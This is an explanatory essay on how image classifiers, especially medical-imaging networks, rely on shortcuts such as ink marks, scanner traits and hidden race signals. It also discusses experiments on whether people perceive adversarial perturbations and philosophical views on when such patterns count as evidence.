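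To find out which anatomy carries the signal, Poplin and colleagues made heat maps like Tschandl and Rinner's. Ophthalmologists who did not know what each network was predicting reviewed 100 images. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but they came from smaller, less accurate networks than the one that scored 0.97. For Korot and colleagues' network, *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health* lists the fovea (the pit responsible for sharp vision), the optic nerve and the main blood vessels. Together, the two studies point to most of the landmarks in a retinal image.

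Direct measurement gives better evidence. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a simple statistical formula that predicted the sex of young adults from measured properties of the retina, with an AUROC of 0.78. On average, women's optic discs were more oval, their retinas reflected more green and blue light, and one artery ran closer to the fovea. At least part of the signal therefore comes from visible anatomy. Each difference is probably too small for a doctor to judge sex from it alone, but a network can combine many of them, as in the model with 10,000 faint pixels.

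### Race from an X-ray

Radiologists widely assume that a scan does not show a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tested this by training networks to predict patients' self-reported race from large collections of chest X-rays from Boston (MIMIC-CXR), Stanford (CheXpert) and Atlanta (Emory). They tested each network on new patients from all three collections. The table gives the AUROC for recognising Black patients.

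| Training images | Tested on Boston | Tested on Stanford | Tested on Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Stanford | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Atlanta | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The scores hardly fell when the hospital changed. The lowest score for any group was 0.91, for Asian patients in Atlanta. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients on chest CT scans (0.96), neck X-rays (0.91) and mammograms (0.81). A later audit, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared a newer network with board-certified radiologists and found that the network's internal coding held much more information about race than the radiologists could get from the X-rays.

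Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations. They first checked how well a patient's recorded details predicted race without the image. Body mass index had an AUROC of 0.55, the diagnoses reached 0.61 at most, and age, sex, diagnoses and build together reached only 0.65. In patients whose scans showed no disease, the network still recognised Black patients with an AUROC of 0.95. Black patients have denser bones on average than White patients, so the researchers also removed the brightest parts of the images, where bone shows up, and the AUROC stayed at about 0.95.

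These tests make each simple explanation less likely, but they don't exclude a combination of bodily differences. Body mass index, for example, doesn't capture how fat and muscle are distributed, which an X-ray shows. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination could be partly responsible. When they trained a network on a set with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUROC was only 0.75, which suggests that disease matters more than the other tests imply. But balancing a dataset often means discarding images, so a smaller training set might explain part of the drop.

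The researchers also filtered the X-rays, much as Yin and colleagues had filtered ImageNet photographs. When only the finest detail was left, neither they nor radiologists could tell that the pictures were X-rays, but networks still predicted race well. Networks could also predict race from heavily blurred images, and they did better than chance on images of four by four pixels. They usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole.

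The X-rays therefore contain information about race in patterns that people cannot interpret. Filtering shows where in an image the signal is, but not what produced it. Differences in body tissue, radiation dose or image-processing software could each affect the whole image.

### How much the machine settings explain

Gichoya and colleagues thought imaging practice was unlikely to explain how the networks recognised race. Networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital still recognised it. In the Boston and Stanford collections, all patients had gone through the same process in the same places, "presumably independently of race".

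That presumption may be wrong, because staff can position patients differently or change the settings on the same machine. According to *RadDiff* (2026), Lotter found in 2024 that image acquisition factors make patients of some races appear less abnormal. A network can then learn these factors as a shortcut and overlook disease.

RadDiff is a system that describes in words how two sets of radiology images differ. Its developers trained a network to predict race from 15,000 chest X-rays, 5,000 each from White, Asian and Black patients. They used RadDiff to compare the images the network most confidently classified as White with those it most confidently classified as Asian. They concluded that race prediction is largely due to non-biological factors.

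This conclusion seems too strong for the method, because describing how two sets of images differ doesn't show which differences the network used. The results from Boston, Stanford and Atlanta also count against an explanation based on local settings, unless staff in all three places treat patients differently by race in the same way. They might, for example, if patients of one race more often arrive too ill to stand and have their X-rays taken in bed.

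Part of the signal doesn't involve shapes. The number of pixels at each brightness level, without their positions, predicts race with an AUROC of 0.77. Brightness depends on both the body and the imaging settings, so this result also leaves open which of them the signal comes from.

Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal category, and their labels record how patients describe themselves. A network can predict these labels from bodily differences that are more common in one group. Even if the signal in an X-ray came entirely from such differences, they would not make someone a member of the group.

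### Skin cancer with the lesion hidden

The skin-lesion contests did not show which parts of the pictures the algorithms relied on. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, covered the lesions to test how accurately an algorithm could still classify the images. They used 2,594 images from the archive behind the contests and 872 from a teaching atlas.

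They hid the lesion in three stages. First they blacked out its interior and left the outline. Then they put a black rectangle over the whole lesion. Finally they enlarged the rectangle to cover about 70% of the image, which in most cases also hid the lesion's size. At each stage, they trained new networks on the masked images and tested them on images masked in the same way.

The networks' accuracy fell at each stage, but even with 70% of the picture covered, their AUROC was above 0.67, the score of 157 German dermatologists in an earlier test with the lesions visible. The comparison is loose because the dermatologists judged different images. The networks still clearly did better than chance, whereas a control network given completely black images scored exactly 0.50.

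Bissoto and colleagues attribute the result to traces of how doctors took the pictures, such as rulers, ink, gel bubbles and dark corners. They think the remaining skin is unlikely to contain medical information, because the standard checklists for diagnosing skin cancer don't use it. This argument is weak, because the surrounding skin can show the sun damage that Tschandl and Rinner studied, and might also reveal the patient's age, which affects the risk of melanoma. The size of the mask could also have helped indicate the diagnosis, since the researchers used a bigger rectangle when a lesion was too large for the standard one, and melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions.

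In another experiment, networks that received only maps of the structures dermatologists look for did worse than networks that saw only the healthy skin around the lesions. The maps were less detailed than a dermatologist's description, but the surrounding skin must have been quite informative, whatever the reason.

Masking shows what a network can learn from the unmasked part of a picture alone, but a network trained on complete pictures might still rely mainly on the lesion. To find out what a trained network uses, one has to change the picture while keeping the network fixed.

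### Drawing on the skin

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes such a test. The researchers used a network approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 images. They photographed 107 moles and 23 melanomas without ink, and again after marking the skin with a violet surgical pen. Then they cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink.

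| | Melanomas recognised, out of 23 | Moles called melanoma, out of 107 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. Surgeons often mark lesions they plan to remove, and the researchers suspect that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training images. The network may have learned to treat ink as a sign of cancer.

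The AUROC fell only slightly because it measures how well a network ranks lesions, and ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike. In a clinic, however, the network reports a melanoma when a lesion's score exceeds a fixed threshold, and the ink pushed many moles over it. An audit based only on the AUROC could have missed most of the problem.

Cropping gave better results than leaving the skin unmarked. The surrounding skin may have caused errors even without ink, or the network may have worked better when the lesion filled more of the picture.

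This is strong evidence about ink, because the lesions and the network were the same. But this kind of test can only check cues that somebody has thought of, and skin images contain many others. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) reports that black frames and ruler marks also correlate strongly with whether a lesion is benign or malignant. Bissoto and colleagues later concluded that existing methods do not remove such biases effectively.

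### COVID-19 and the test at a new hospital

Early in the pandemic, researchers reported that networks could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that such systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The systems seemed accurate but failed in new hospitals.

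DeGrave and colleagues blame the way researchers had obtained the training images, which they call almost ideal for producing shortcuts. If all the COVID-19 images come from one group of hospitals and all the others from another, a network can get nearly every answer right by recognising which group an image came from. It can use any difference between the two sets of images, including details that no radiologist would notice.

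*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a more specific check, using networks called "detectives" that are each trained to detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 images in a collection from the rest, the collection contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A negative result rules out only the shortcuts that the detectives can detect.

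Some shortcuts in medical images are obvious. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes software for detecting shortcuts, gives the example of networks that recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it. Such a network may miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. In another example, the scanner used to take an X-ray perfectly predicted whether the image was labelled "hip fracture". *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also identifies the patient's position and text printed on the image as shortcuts, and warns that collecting more data does not necessarily help.

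Testing a network at a new hospital can expose a shortcut without anyone having to guess what it is. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that a network can pass such a test without relying on disease, because the new hospital might, for example, also insert chest drains and photograph its sickest patients lying down. Bissoto and colleagues trained networks on the archive and tested them on the atlas. Accuracy fell, but the networks could still classify pictures with the lesion hidden, possibly because the two collections had the same biases.

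A network may fail at a new hospital because the images there obscure a real sign, so failure doesn't prove that it relied on a shortcut either. This could be why Korot and colleagues' network became less accurate on photographs from elsewhere.

### Beer, beans and knees

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling showed that a network can appear to discover an absurd medical fact. They trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. ZME Science reports accuracies of 73% for beer and 63% for beans, and says the results were statistically significant, though the accuracies are hard to judge without knowing how many patients avoided each.

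According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks often relied on differences between X-ray machines or on markers of the clinic that took the image. If people near one clinic eat more beans than people near another, recognising the clinic helps to predict who eats beans. The networks could also learn to predict the year of an X-ray. The researchers had little success in stopping the networks from using such clues, because when they tried to block one, the networks used another.

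Some of the patterns may have been anatomical rather than technical. On average, men have larger knees than women and drink more beer, so a network that could recognise a man's knee would have some evidence about whether the patient drinks beer. That evidence might still be useful at a new hospital, although the shape of a knee neither causes beer drinking nor results from it.

Heat maps would not have exposed the mistake. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* notes that the bean predictions came with spurious heat maps. Similarly, *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system whose heat maps matched radiologists' judgment of where in the lungs to look, but its developers still found signs of bias in their data. A heat map shows a region but not which property of it matters. It might highlight the lungs because of disease or a difference in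 contrast, so the maps of the optic disc are weaker evidence than the measurements of its shape.

Hill told New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) that people want to assume a network sees what a human would see "if we only had just better vision". The race and retina results encourage that assumption because the networks do find information that specialists miss. The knee X-rays also contained such information, but the researchers learned nothing from it about how beer affects knees.

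### Matched patients and generated images

Researchers can test a suspected explanation by comparing patients who are alike in that respect. Gichoya and colleagues grouped patients by body mass index and found that the AUROC for race stayed between 0.92 and 0.99 within the groups, so differences in body mass index could not explain much of the result. But researchers can only match patients on what a hospital has recorded and what they suspect matters, and few would have thought to match the knee patients by the year of their X-rays.

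Another way is to generate a counterfactual image, which shows how the same patient's scan might look with one thing changed. *RoentMod*, published in 2026, does this for chest X-rays. Its developers added the signs of one disease to real images without disease and found that existing networks also gave higher probabilities for other diseases. The networks may have learned that two diseases tend to occur together instead of what each looks like.

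The result may also be medically reasonable, because pneumonia and fluid in the lungs can look alike on an X-ray, so signs of one are some evidence of the other. The generator is another source of uncertainty. It learned from hospital images, so when it adds a disease, it may also add whatever usually accompanies the disease in those images, such as a tube or a change in contrast. The ink experiment didn't have this problem, because the researchers altered the skin itself.

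Some audits examine a network's internal coding of images instead of altering the images. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared the coding of 127,118 chest X-rays across sexes and races. If the coding differs between groups, it contains information about group membership, but the network may not use that information for diagnosis, so the study also measured how well the network detected disease in each group.

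In the audit that compared a newer network with radiologists, the network also encoded race and missed disease more often in some groups, including Black women. The gaps between groups were larger for the network than for the radiologists. Such gaps would be expected if the network used race as a shortcut, but they could also arise if the training labels were less accurate for some groups or if their X-rays differed in quality. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the information about race and nothing else, which is difficult when that information is spread over the whole image.

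## Experiments on what people perceive in perturbed images

The pattern that lets a network recognise race in an X-ray might also influence radiologists who cannot describe it, and asking them what they see would not reveal that influence. Perturbations might also influence people in ways that asking would not reveal. Researchers had long assumed that perturbations mean nothing to people, but hardly anyone tested this before 2018.

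The results depend on what "meaningless" means. If a photograph of a dog carries a perturbation towards "cat", the perturbation could be meaningless to a person in three ways:

- The person does not notice it and cannot tell the altered photograph from the original.
- The person notices it, perhaps as a faint speckle, but cannot name the class it points to.
- It has no effect on the person's judgement, even when he or she has to guess.

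People might choose "cat" slightly more often because of a perturbation they don't notice, or ignore speckle they can see clearly. Whether people notice a perturbation depends largely on its size. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people to spot altered images. The study used a limit of 8/255 for its example of a highly perturbed image, and 1/255 to warn people that some changes are hard to see.

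### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Gamaleldin Elsayed of Google Brain and his colleagues reported the first thorough test in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. The usual way to compute a perturbation requires knowing a network's weights, and nobody knows the brain's equivalent, so the team relied on perturbations transferring from networks to people. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once and, for the main test, kept it only if it fooled all ten. They also added a layer to each network that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does.

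The 38 participants sorted pictures of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random black-and-white patterns, and the participant pressed one of two buttons. The perturbations were 32 units in size, four times the usual limit, and people could see them.

People made more errors on these pictures than on controls with the same perturbation flipped upside down. Flipping the perturbation keeps its strength but misaligns it with the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues, who included this experiment in their later paper, put the difference in error rates at 4 to 9 percentage points.

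People might have made more errors only because the perturbation made the dogs harder to recognise, not because it made them look like cats. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included pictures for which both answers were wrong. A participant might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" at a size of 40, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". For all three pairs of classes, people chose the target class more than half the time. The bias was statistically significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

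These perturbations were visible and affected judgement, at least under time pressure. With unlimited time, people generally classified the pictures correctly. In a later version of the cat and dog test without a time limit, Veerabadran's group still found an error rate of 13.5%, against 8.9% with the upside-down control. They accept that such large perturbations may work partly by covering up the details that distinguish the two animals.

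### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can name the class that a network assigns to a strange image. Many of their images were "fooling images" rather than altered photographs. A program generates these from scratch so that a network confidently classifies them as an object. One was a golden blob that a network classified as a bagel. Zhou and Firestone recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments, and in all but one asked them to guess how the network had classified the images.

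Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported that between 81% and 98% of the participants in each experiment agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that this count made the agreement look much stronger than it was. In two of the experiments, people chose from 48 labels for each of 48 images. Someone guessing blindly would match the network once on average, so a person who matched it twice counted as agreeing. By that standard, about 45% of people guessing blindly would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the network on as many as half the images.

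Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average share of images on which people gave the network's answer.

| Images and task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
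| Images like television static, eight to choose from | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface, two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

The agreement between people and networks was real but mostly modest, and it varied a lot between images. One image that a network classified as a chain-link fence looked like one. But on 21 of the 48 fooling images, people agreed with the network no more often than chance when they could choose from all the labels.

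How often people chose the network's label for an image depended on the other answer options. For example, the network classified an image containing a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano. Dujmović and colleagues offered 100 people the options "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which fit an orange curve. Across ten images with options chosen this way, these people picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Another 100 people picked it 49.8% of the time when the other three options were random labels.

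The low score is not surprising, since the researchers chose competing labels that seemed to fit the pictures. But the network's 1,000 labels included the same competitors, and it still classified the image as "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. People could use the orange curve to rule out most labels but not to identify the right one.

The choice of images mattered just as much. When Dujmović and colleagues replaced fooling images with others that the network classified the same way and just as confidently, people's agreement with the network could fall below chance. They also generated new static-like images by a standard method and asked people to pick the one that matched a given class. People did no better than chance overall, and not significantly better on any single image. Zhou and Firestone's static-like images may have been easier because many of them have a small object-like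 patch near the centre, visible on very close inspection. People also became more accurate over the eight trials, though by the end they could rule out images they had already used.

People could plainly see the patterns in these experiments, which tested whether they could name them. Given a short list of labels, people can sometimes name the class of an image that first looks like nonsense, but there are other images they can't name even with the list. Zhou and Firestone add that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one, but a classifier gives the same kind of answer in both cases.

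They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the perturbed image of a panda. Such perturbations are often too small to change any pixel on a monitor, so people may fail because of the limits of their eyes or the screen, which would reveal little about how they recognise animals. Dujmović and colleagues reply that poor eyesight cannot be the main difference between people and networks, because some methods fool networks by changing an object's colour or pose, which people see clearly but ignore when identifying the object.

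### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested small perturbations by showing participants two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asking, for instance, which looked more like a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so participants could not use its visible class to choose between them. The perturbations were computed against six networks and had sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 units.

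The table describes the three main experiments, using "cat" as the example. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for how far people's rate of choosing the first version exceeded 50%.

| Photograph | First version | Second version | People | Above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Towards "cat" | Away from "cat" | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Another class | Towards "cat" | Same perturbation, mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
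| Another class | Towards "cat" | Towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

In the first experiment, people could have preferred the sharper picture. The third experiment rules out most explanations of this kind, because people judged the same pairs of versions on two questions, and their choices changed when the question changed from which version looked more like a cat to which looked more like a truck. A general preference for one version would have led to the same choice both times.

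The effect was small. In the third experiment, with perturbations of 2 units, people's choices agreed with the networks' prediction 52% of the time. The choices of a network not used to compute the perturbations agreed 85.3% of the time. Two percentage points above chance is too small a difference to spot in one person's answers, but over several hundred people the result is unlikely to be a coincidence (p = 0.002). When participants classified single altered pictures, they made few errors even at 16 units.

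This is good evidence that some small perturbations affect people's judgement. It does not show that people failed to notice the perturbations, because someone can answer such a question either by spotting a difference or by following a vague impression. In a control experiment, participants perceived the perturbed pictures as more distorted than the mirrored controls, though Veerabadran's group found that this did not explain the participants' choices.

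The result is also evidence against one explanation of the transfer experiments, that separately trained networks respond to the same perturbation because they acquired the same fault from the same training images. People learned what cats look like from the world, not from ImageNet. If a perturbation towards "cat" makes an omelette look slightly more cat-like to them, it probably contains something that people also associate with cats.

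But Veerabadran and colleagues used unusual perturbations. They computed them against several networks together and made them keep working when the picture was shifted, shrunk or rotated. Crawford and colleagues found that perturbations that exploit only one network tend to fail such tests, so this procedure probably removed many of them. Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations in their retraining experiments against a single network, and people may not respond to those in the same way.

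### Perturbations computed against robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained far larger effects by computing perturbations against adversarially trained networks. They showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal.

Like Ilyas and colleagues, Gaziv and colleagues limited the perturbation's total length, but they set a higher limit of 30. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, would change each by about 20 units, compared with 2.3 in the retraining experiment on CIFAR-10. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that people still recognise objects reliably under random noise of this strength.

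Perturbations designed only to disrupt the right answer led people to choose something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the perturbations were aimed at a particular target class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations from an ordinarily trained network of the same design had no targeted effect, and neither did mixing in a real photograph of the target class, limited to the same total length. The disruption was about as strong when people saw the picture for 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on brief viewing. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people's answers as much as networks' answers.

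At this strength, the perturbations were not meaningless in any of the three senses, because people could name the new animal. Their answers may not even have been mistakes. If most viewers see a bird in an altered photograph of a dog, "dog" may no longer be the correct label. Elsayed and colleagues had asked whether a perturbation fools people or changes what the picture shows, and they relied on the judgments of viewers with unlimited time to answer this.

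Gaziv and colleagues showed that people's answers can also change sharply after fairly small changes to an image's pixels, if a program computes which changes to make. The experiment does not show that people respond to non-robust features, because perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network mainly change robust ones.

The two experiments used very different tests, which may explain why Gaziv's group found no targeted effect with the ordinary network despite the 52% that Veerabadran's group found. If a dog is plainly visible and "dog" is one of nine options, a faint resemblance to a cat will rarely change the answer, but it can affect which of two versions of the same picture people choose. Gaziv's group also made its ordinary perturbations with one network, without the steps that Veerabadran's group took to make theirs transfer.

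*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) extends the comparison to brain scans. It uses networks to model how brain regions respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The researchers chose perturbations that were too small to notice in a pilot test. These revealed brain-like directions of change in models built on adversarially trained networks, but not in models built on standard ones. The study used existing scans of people looking at photographs, and it is still unknown how a real brain responds to such targeted patterns.

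### Similar answers from different features

If people respond slightly to some of the perturbations that change a network's answer, features do not divide neatly into those people use and those only networks use. The difference is partly one of degree, because a pattern that determines a network's answer may have only a small influence on a person's. Other patterns may not influence people at all. Chance-level results, such as those for the new static-like images, are consistent with no influence, but the experiments could also have missed an influence as small as two choices in a hundred.

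People and networks may lean towards the same class because of different features. A perturbation alters thousands of pixel values and can change many features at once. For example, a perturbation towards "cat" might slightly sharpen a pointed outline and also add a fine regularity to the texture. A person might respond only to the outline, and a network mainly to the texture. Goh found signs of such a mixture of features in the retraining experiments.

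Some of Veerabadran's results suggest that visible structure explains at least part of people's response. In a further experiment, 396 people compared 16-unit perturbations from two types of network. They preferred those from networks that rely more on shape, and their choices correlated weakly with how much edge-like structure the perturbations contained (0.16). Across the three main experiments, a picture's influence on people also correlated only weakly with its influence on a separate network (0.13 to 0.29). Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. That seems reasonable, but the correlations are weak enough that each could be relying on different regularities.

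A robust network doesn't necessarily use the features people use. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites evidence that robust networks still make different errors from people, and may not use human-like features unless researchers specifically train them to. The title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes the same point.

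People also differ in what they perceive. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated images near the boundaries between a network's classes, such as frog and turtle, to bring out these differences. Adjusting a network to one person's answers improved its accuracy by about 2%, and the study then made images designed to steer particular individuals. A pattern that means nothing to one viewer may therefore influence another, and an average over hundreds of people would hide this.

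## When a predictive pattern counts as evidence for a class

What people can perceive in an image would matter less if a pattern could be good evidence without anyone perceiving it. Philosophers of science have long asked what makes one pattern a better basis for prediction than another that fits the same observations. Buckner argues that adversarial examples reopen this question, because networks seem to predict well from patterns that people neither notice nor understand.

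### Green and grue

He starts with a riddle by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain time or blue after it. If that time is the year 2100, every emerald examined so far is also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the statements predict different colours for 2101. Nobody takes the second one seriously, yet it is hard to say what is wrong with it.

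Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to prefer "green", because which definition contains a date depends on the words one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before 2100, green after) would define "green" as "grue before 2100 and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of classification, which may be a historical accident.

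Image classification has the same problem because many rules fit the training images equally well but disagree about other images. Nakkiran's furriness feature is a rule much like "grue", since it changes sign on images that never occur naturally.

Another American philosopher, W. V. Quine, answered Goodman by appealing to evolution. Human ancestors survived partly because they grouped things in ways that helped them predict what would happen, so people have some reason to trust the similarities that strike them as natural. But Quine also expected mature sciences to gradually replace this inborn sense of similarity with whatever groupings make theories successful. Zoologists, for example, stopped classifying whales as fish even though they look alike.

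Buckner considers non-robust features unnatural in Quine's sense because a perturbation changes a network's answer but not a person's. But Quine never showed that unnatural features are bad for prediction, and his followers should probably accept them if they make science more successful. Buckner's example is AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold and, in its first contest, beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. He speculates that such networks rely on patterns spread over the whole protein chain, which may resemble the non-robust features of image classifiers.

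Evolution gives little reason to trust people's judgement of dermatoscope pictures, since no ancestor's survival depended on them. Like evolution, training selects features that work, but usually within a single collection of images. Success on a million photographs gathered in the same way is a reason to take a pattern seriously, but only weak evidence that it will work in other settings.

### Useful artefacts

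Researchers had mostly argued over whether non-robust features were random noise or real patterns in the data. Buckner thinks some may be artefacts, systematic patterns that arise from an interaction between an instrument and the world. An artefact can help with prediction and still mislead anyone who doesn't know where it came from.

The shape and colour of a lens flare, for example, depend as much on the lens and its filters as on the light that causes it. A viewer who knows about lenses can still use the flare as evidence of where the light is, but someone who doesn't might mistake a flare in a *Star Trek* film for a weapon firing.

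The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. Adding up smooth waves can approximate almost any repeating signal. Suppose the signal jumps back and forth between −1 and +1. With five waves, the sum overshoots to about 1.18 just after the jump up. With 125 waves, it still reaches about 1.18, but the peak is 25 times closer to the jump. No finite number of waves removes the overshoot, which is good evidence of where the jump is but poor evidence of how high the signal goes.

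Whether to use an artefact therefore depends on the purpose. Buckner imagines a doctor who analyses the heart's electrical signal in this way. The overshoots might help the doctor separate the phases of a heartbeat, but using their height to calibrate a pacemaker could be a serious mistake.

Superposition could produce useful artefacts inside a network. The bicycle in the earlier example gave a false whisker reading, but that reading reliably indicates spokes.

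The relabelling experiments do not rule out artefacts. The patterns that the new networks learned could come from the camera or from image compression. They could also come from a quirk in how both the old and new networks process photographs.

### How to recognise an artefact

Buckner calls for a theory of the artefacts that networks produce, including which designs and training settings produce which kinds. Work on image-generating networks provides a precedent. Early ones left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced the patterns to the step size in one of the network's operations, and could then reduce or remove them by changing that operation.

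He suggests beginning with a catalogue of non-robust features, based on the two kinds that Goh constructed. Science might keep the sums of many weak patterns. It could discard the mixtures of a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one, because the useful part alone predicts at least as well. (Buckner describes the sums as robust, although Goh offered them as examples of useful features that are not.)

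A second proposal is triangulation, which sociologists use when they have no fully trustworthy method. They ask the same question in several ways and trust an answer more if it keeps coming up. Researchers could similarly train networks on the same images in many ways and check whether the same feature appears each time. The existing results are mixed by this standard. Perturbations often transfer between network designs trained with labels, but Li and colleagues found that they transferred poorly between training methods. Buckner also acknowledges that it is hard to know which settings to vary before knowing which ones cause artefacts.

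The longer version of his article adds a test by intervention. While living in Germany, Buckner often cycled through a forest where sunlight flickering through the trees gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in the country, so for him they perfectly predicted that forest on a sunny day. But if he had taken medication to stop the aura, nothing in the forest would have changed. By contrast, if scientists could make a protein fold as they intended by changing a pattern in its chain, this would be strong evidence that the pattern was not just an artefact.

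The test is less suitable for photographs, because changing a picture doesn't change the animal. Erasing the whiskers from a photograph of a cat does not alter the cat, although whiskers are a real part of it. One would have to change the animal or the camera and see whether the pattern in new photographs changed too. Buckner himself thinks intervention may be too strict a requirement for some sciences.

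### Features for which nobody has a concept

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was reacting to subtle cues from its trainer. Networks that use shortcuts have a similar weakness. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) raises the opposite concern, that a network might succeed by using features that do work on new data but for which people have no concept. People would then have accurate predictions they didn't understand, and the network probably couldn't provide an explanation.

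Boge doubts that networks have concepts, even alien ones. He thinks they develop "functional concept proxies", internal structures that function as concepts in some tasks but fail to in others. One of his reasons is that tiny changes to an image can alter a network's answer. He compares this to a police officer who fails to recognise a fugitive wearing a little make-up. Nobody would explain that mistake by saying that the officer had alien concepts. Boge finds it more plausible that parts of the network have become correlated with certain pixel patterns, and that a small change can destroy the correlation.

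This is a reasonable argument about concepts, but it doesn't show that the pixel patterns are poor evidence. A supermarket till identifies a packet by its barcode and will misidentify it if someone swaps the sticker, but in an ordinary shop the barcode is still excellent evidence of what is in the packet. Boge's own problem arises only if networks can find reliable features without having concepts of them.

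### A perturbed dog is still a dog

Buckner (2021) suggests that networks' answers on adversarial images may be correct. He points out that nobody trained the networks to make Zhou and Firestone's distinction between resembling a duck and looking like a real one, which children and adult chimpanzees also find difficult. He adds that people may fail to use non-robust features only because their perception or cognition is less acute than the networks'.

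If a photograph shows a dog and a perturbation makes a network answer "cat", the answer is wrong. An animal is a dog because of its biology and descent, which editing an image file doesn't affect. Buckner wrote in his earlier article that there is usually no truth about what adversarial images depict. That seems right for images that a program generates from scratch, but not for a photograph somebody took of a real dog.

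A pattern in a photograph can be connected with being a cat even though it doesn't make the animal a cat. This applies to visible features too, since painting whiskers on a photograph of a dog wouldn't turn the dog into a cat. The pattern is connected with being a cat if whatever makes the animal a cat also tends to put the pattern into photographs of it. A cat's genes give it whiskers, and they might also give its fur a regularity too faint for people to see. A trace left by the software of a website for cat owners has no such connection, even if it predicts "cat" equally well in one collection of photographs.

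A network can therefore score well on ordinary photographs without having learned the class that people had in mind. The online essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the example of a network that is supposed to recognise birds but may have learned a strange set of images that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds.

### Evidence that someone may have planted

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a pattern should count, and how that changes if someone may have added it:

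odds of "cat" with the pattern = odds without it × P(pattern | cat) / P(pattern | dog)

Suppose a faint pattern occurs in 40% of cat photographs, so P(pattern | cat) is 0.4, and in 2% of dog photographs. The pattern is then 20 times as likely in a cat photograph as in a dog photograph. If cats and dogs are equally common, finding the pattern raises the odds of "cat" from 1:1 to 20:1, a probability of about 95%.

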